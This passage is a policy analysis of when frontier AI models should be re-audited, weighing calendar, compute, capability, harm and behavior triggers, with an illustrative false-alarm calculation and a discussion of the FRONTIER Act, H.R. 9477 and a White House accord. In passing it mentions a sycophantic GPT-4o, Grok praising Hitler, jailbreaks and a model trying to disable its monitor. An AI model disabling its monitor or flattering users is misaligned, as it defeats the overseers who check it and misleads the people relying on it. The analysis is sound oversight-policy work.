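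To fix this, the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set criteria, which may be optimistic. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's legislative proposal, Khan (2026) points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Khan expects the same fight over how to define "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior".

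The response to a trigger can also be too weak. Khan argues that "detection without a defined consequence does not bind", and a vague trigger that only ever produced log entries would change very little. Log entries therefore need to be able to lead to further action. For example, a rule could require a re-test after three entries about the same serious behavior within a month.

### How many audits would find something

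Serious problems are probably rare among updates, so even a fairly accurate trigger will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that developers make 1,000 updates a year and 10 of them make a model materially riskier. Suppose also that the trigger catches 90 percent of the risky updates and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

- Of the 10 risky updates, the trigger flags 9.
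- Of the 990 others, it flags 0.05 × 990, or about 50.
- If every flag leads to an audit, there are about 59 audits, and 9 ÷ 58.5, or 15 percent, find a material problem.

The trigger does much better than choosing at random, since 59 random audits would be expected to include fewer than one of the risky updates. But about 50 developers a year would pay for an audit that found nothing. If an audit costs $1 million, each risky update that the trigger finds costs about $6.5 million. That is a low price for finding an update that could have helped somebody attack a power grid, but a high one for finding an update that made a shopping assistant slightly worse. If a tripped trigger led directly to suspension, about 50 suspensions a year would be needless, and neither industry nor government would tolerate that for long.

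A cheap re-test before the audit can greatly reduce both the number of false alarms that are audited and the total cost. If the re-test confirms 90 percent of the real problems and 10 percent of the false alarms, about 8 real problems and 5 false alarms go on to an audit, and 62 percent of audits find something. At $20,000 per re-test, the total cost falls from about $58.5 million to $14.2 million. However, the two stages together miss about two risky updates instead of one.

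The share also depends on how common risky updates are, which nobody knows.

| Risky updates per 1,000 | Audits that find something, without a re-test | With a re-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 | 15 percent | 62 percent |
| 100 | 67 percent | 95 percent |

These figures assume that the re-test's errors are independent of the trigger's. If the trigger tripped because a model had begun to write shorter answers, a re-test that also measured length would confirm nearly every false alarm. The re-test should therefore measure harm rather than changes in behavior. For example, if a hiring tool's recommendations have changed on 6 percent of stored applications, the re-test could check whether the tool still shortlists equally qualified men and women at the same rate.

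The 5 percent false alarm rate is also optimistic. A trigger that responded to any detectable change might flag half of harmless updates. Without a re-test, fewer than 2 percent of audits would then find anything.

### What each type of trigger misses

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | New York City's yearly bias audit | Nobody has to notice a problem first | Changes between audits |
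| Compute | The 10^26 operations in American laws and bills | Developers know before training whether it applies | Dangerous small models, and changes after training |
| Capability | Commerce Department thresholds under H.R. 9477 | Close to what attackers could do with the model | A model that is no more capable but behaves worse |
| Harm | Serious incidents under the EU AI Act | Few false alarms | Near misses, and harm that nobody traces to the model |
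| Behavior | A measured rise in dangerous advice | Works whatever caused the change | Faults already in the baseline, and anything the tests don't cover |

#### Calendar audits

If a risky update is equally likely to arrive on any day, a yearly audit will follow it by six months on average, and a six-monthly audit by three. A company that knows the audit date can also make its riskiest changes just after the auditor leaves. However, an audit on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on a measure the company could game, and it can find problems that were there from the start.

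How much a periodic examination finds depends on its scope, and the FRONTIER Act contains two kinds. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they had complied with their own published safety framework. A model could develop a dangerous new behavior without the company violating that framework. For the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a verification organization would also judge whether the framework and other safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. The second kind is much more likely to find a behavior that nobody had planned for.

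#### Compute and capability thresholds

Compute thresholds work better for deciding which developers a law should cover than for deciding when to re-examine a model. A new system prompt uses no training compute, and the fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment uses very little. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the department could not extend the Act to those models without a new law.

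Capability thresholds deal with that problem, since a small model that can design a weapon is as dangerous as a large one. They also cover a risk that a behavior trigger may miss: a model that refuses every dangerous request could still help an attacker who found a jailbreak. But they are of little use in a case like the sycophantic GPT-4o, which had become worse for its users without gaining any dangerous capability.

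Some companies' safety frameworks have combined these triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full reassessment when a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold in risky areas, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as raw computing power. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither rule was based on changes in behavior, so a faulty system prompt like the one that made Grok praise Hitler would not have triggered either. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

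In a June 2026 proposal, which Khan reprints, OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluating later versions of a model but leaves policymakers to set them. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company's own re-evaluation rule would become enforceable, because the bill also requires developers to comply with their frameworks.

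#### Harm reports

A trigger based on harm rarely gives a false alarm, but it trips only after someone has been hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes four stages. A hazard is a flaw in the system, a situation exposes that flaw to the outside world, a near miss could have caused harm, and a harm event does cause it. Most behavior triggers would operate at the first three stages, so they would come earlier than harm reports but rest on weaker evidence that anything is wrong.

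Harm reports also depend on who sends them. The two researchers reviewed nine industries with established reporting and found that the best-covered ones collect reports from many kinds of people. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programs for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. One study estimated that 91 percent of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the agency's systems. No one has a comparable figure for chatbots, but it would surely be much lower, because bad advice is harder to notice than a bird in an engine.

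### Disagreements over when to audit again

Facchini argues that a re-audit should follow a change to the model instead of a date, because the provider decides how long an audit stays accurate. A yearly audit could be out of date after a week or still accurate after 14 months. Facchini bases this on two questions about any audit finding, which are whether it describes one model or a class of models, and who controls changes to the model. Because providers control changes, Facchini would require them to announce them. Facchini would also have auditors examine classes of models instead of single ones, because the bias toward elite founders outlasted individual models.

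The rule is weak because it relies on the provider's announcement, and a provider may not expect an update to matter, as happened with GPT-4o. It would also miss changes in behavior caused by changes in the users or the web.

Continuous monitoring does not rely on announcements. Minkkinen and colleagues, whom Facchini cites, consider periodic audits unsuitable for systems that keep changing, and propose near-real-time checks inside the organization that uses the system. These checks should catch a sudden fault like Grok's, which lasted only 16 hours. Facchini objects that such proposals assume the organization watching the system can also change it. A hospital that rents a model can notice it getting worse and stop using it, but can't repair it. When a company monitors itself, the monitoring also lacks the independence of an audit.

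Frequent testing by outsiders is a middle course. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from an accountants' institute and an AI certification body that retests AI agents every quarter. That would cut the average time between a risky change and the next test to about six weeks.

Others would rather have a list of qualifying changes, like the criteria that the Commerce Department would write under the FRONTIER Act or the flowchart that European regulators use for medical software. A developer can then check whether a change qualifies before making it, which also makes a list the safest basis for penalties. But a list can only include changes that somebody thought of. It would probably include "replaces the underlying model" but omit "adds an instruction to be less wordy", which was enough to damage Claude Code.

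The last group wants no new audit duties. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the House bill could put trade secrets at risk.

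Trade secrets seem a manageable problem, since the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and require their compliance auditors to read documents on the premises. A better argument against audit duties is that nobody is ready to carry them out. Khan, who does not oppose audits, finds no agreed ways to measure loss of control and no real pool of qualified auditors. He also warns that the requirements could impose a cost on start-ups trying to enter the top tier. An audit without a sound method could even do harm if customers took a clean report as proof of safety.

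This is a good reason to start with duties that don't need mature methods, such as keeping logs and storing old answers, but a weaker reason to have no duties, since auditors are unlikely to develop skills that nobody pays for. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Washington Examiner that doing without independent verifiers was riskier than relying on them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the bill was "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

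### Who would carry out the audits

Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments, outside auditors are due to start very soon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the six companies later accepted:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
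| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably check. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and Desai points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications might bring it business, but the accord does leave this gap. An auditor who had helped design a company's controls could apparently then approve them.

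The FRONTIER Act would fill much of this gap. Verification organizations would need a license, and to get one they would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose it if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This incentive matters because the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

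The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an assessor. If the department took all 180 days, the first assessments might not start until about a year and a half after the bill became law.

Khan suggests that the government could carry out the assessments itself. Private assessors make sense when officials can't handle all the assessments, as with cloud computing services that sell to federal agencies, but there are only about five leading AI developers. Government assessors would not depend on fees from the companies they examine, and they could more easily use classified information about weapons. Khan accepts that more versions could mean more assessments, and that a mix of government and private assessors might then be reasonable.

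The number of false alarms also affects whether a government team can keep up with its audits. In the example above, the team would have about 59 audits a year without a re-test and 13 with one. It might manage 13 but fall far behind with 59. A law should also specify what happens when the team is late. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if the government missed its deadline for an evaluation, so a heavy workload would weaken the check. Khan prefers a limited extension.

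Even an evaluation that arrives on time may not stop a release. OpenAI's proposal would leave the release decision with the developer, so its evaluators could go no higher on the ladder than an audit. Anthropic proposed in the same month that the government be able to block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

### Limits on what regulators can do with a report

A trigger that starts with a developer's own report works only if developers are willing to report. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems usually aim either to help people learn from incidents or to hold somebody responsible for them. Few do both, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to stay silent. They suggest that two systems may be necessary, such as a protected one for companies and a separate one in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

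The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, H.R. 9477, goes a long way toward protecting the developer. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments at all levels would also be barred from using the information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" that company. There are three exceptions:

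- Agencies can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The Commerce Department can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The company stays liable for the incident if somebody can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

It is uncertain whether a report under this bill could lead to an audit. Ordering one because of a report looks like using the information to regulate. The department could answer that it was trying to prevent a risk to public safety, which seems right for a model that has tried to disable its monitor. That argument would be harder to make for a milder fault or for a routine re-audit a year later. If the audit uncovered a violation, the company could say that the evidence was not independent of the report, because nobody would have looked without it.

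By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would expressly let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. Reporting an incident could then lead to an audit, which gives a developer more reason to decide that a doubtful event was not an incident. As a compromise, regulators could order a re-test or an audit after a report but waive fines for what the company promptly disclosed, much as aviation regulators do.
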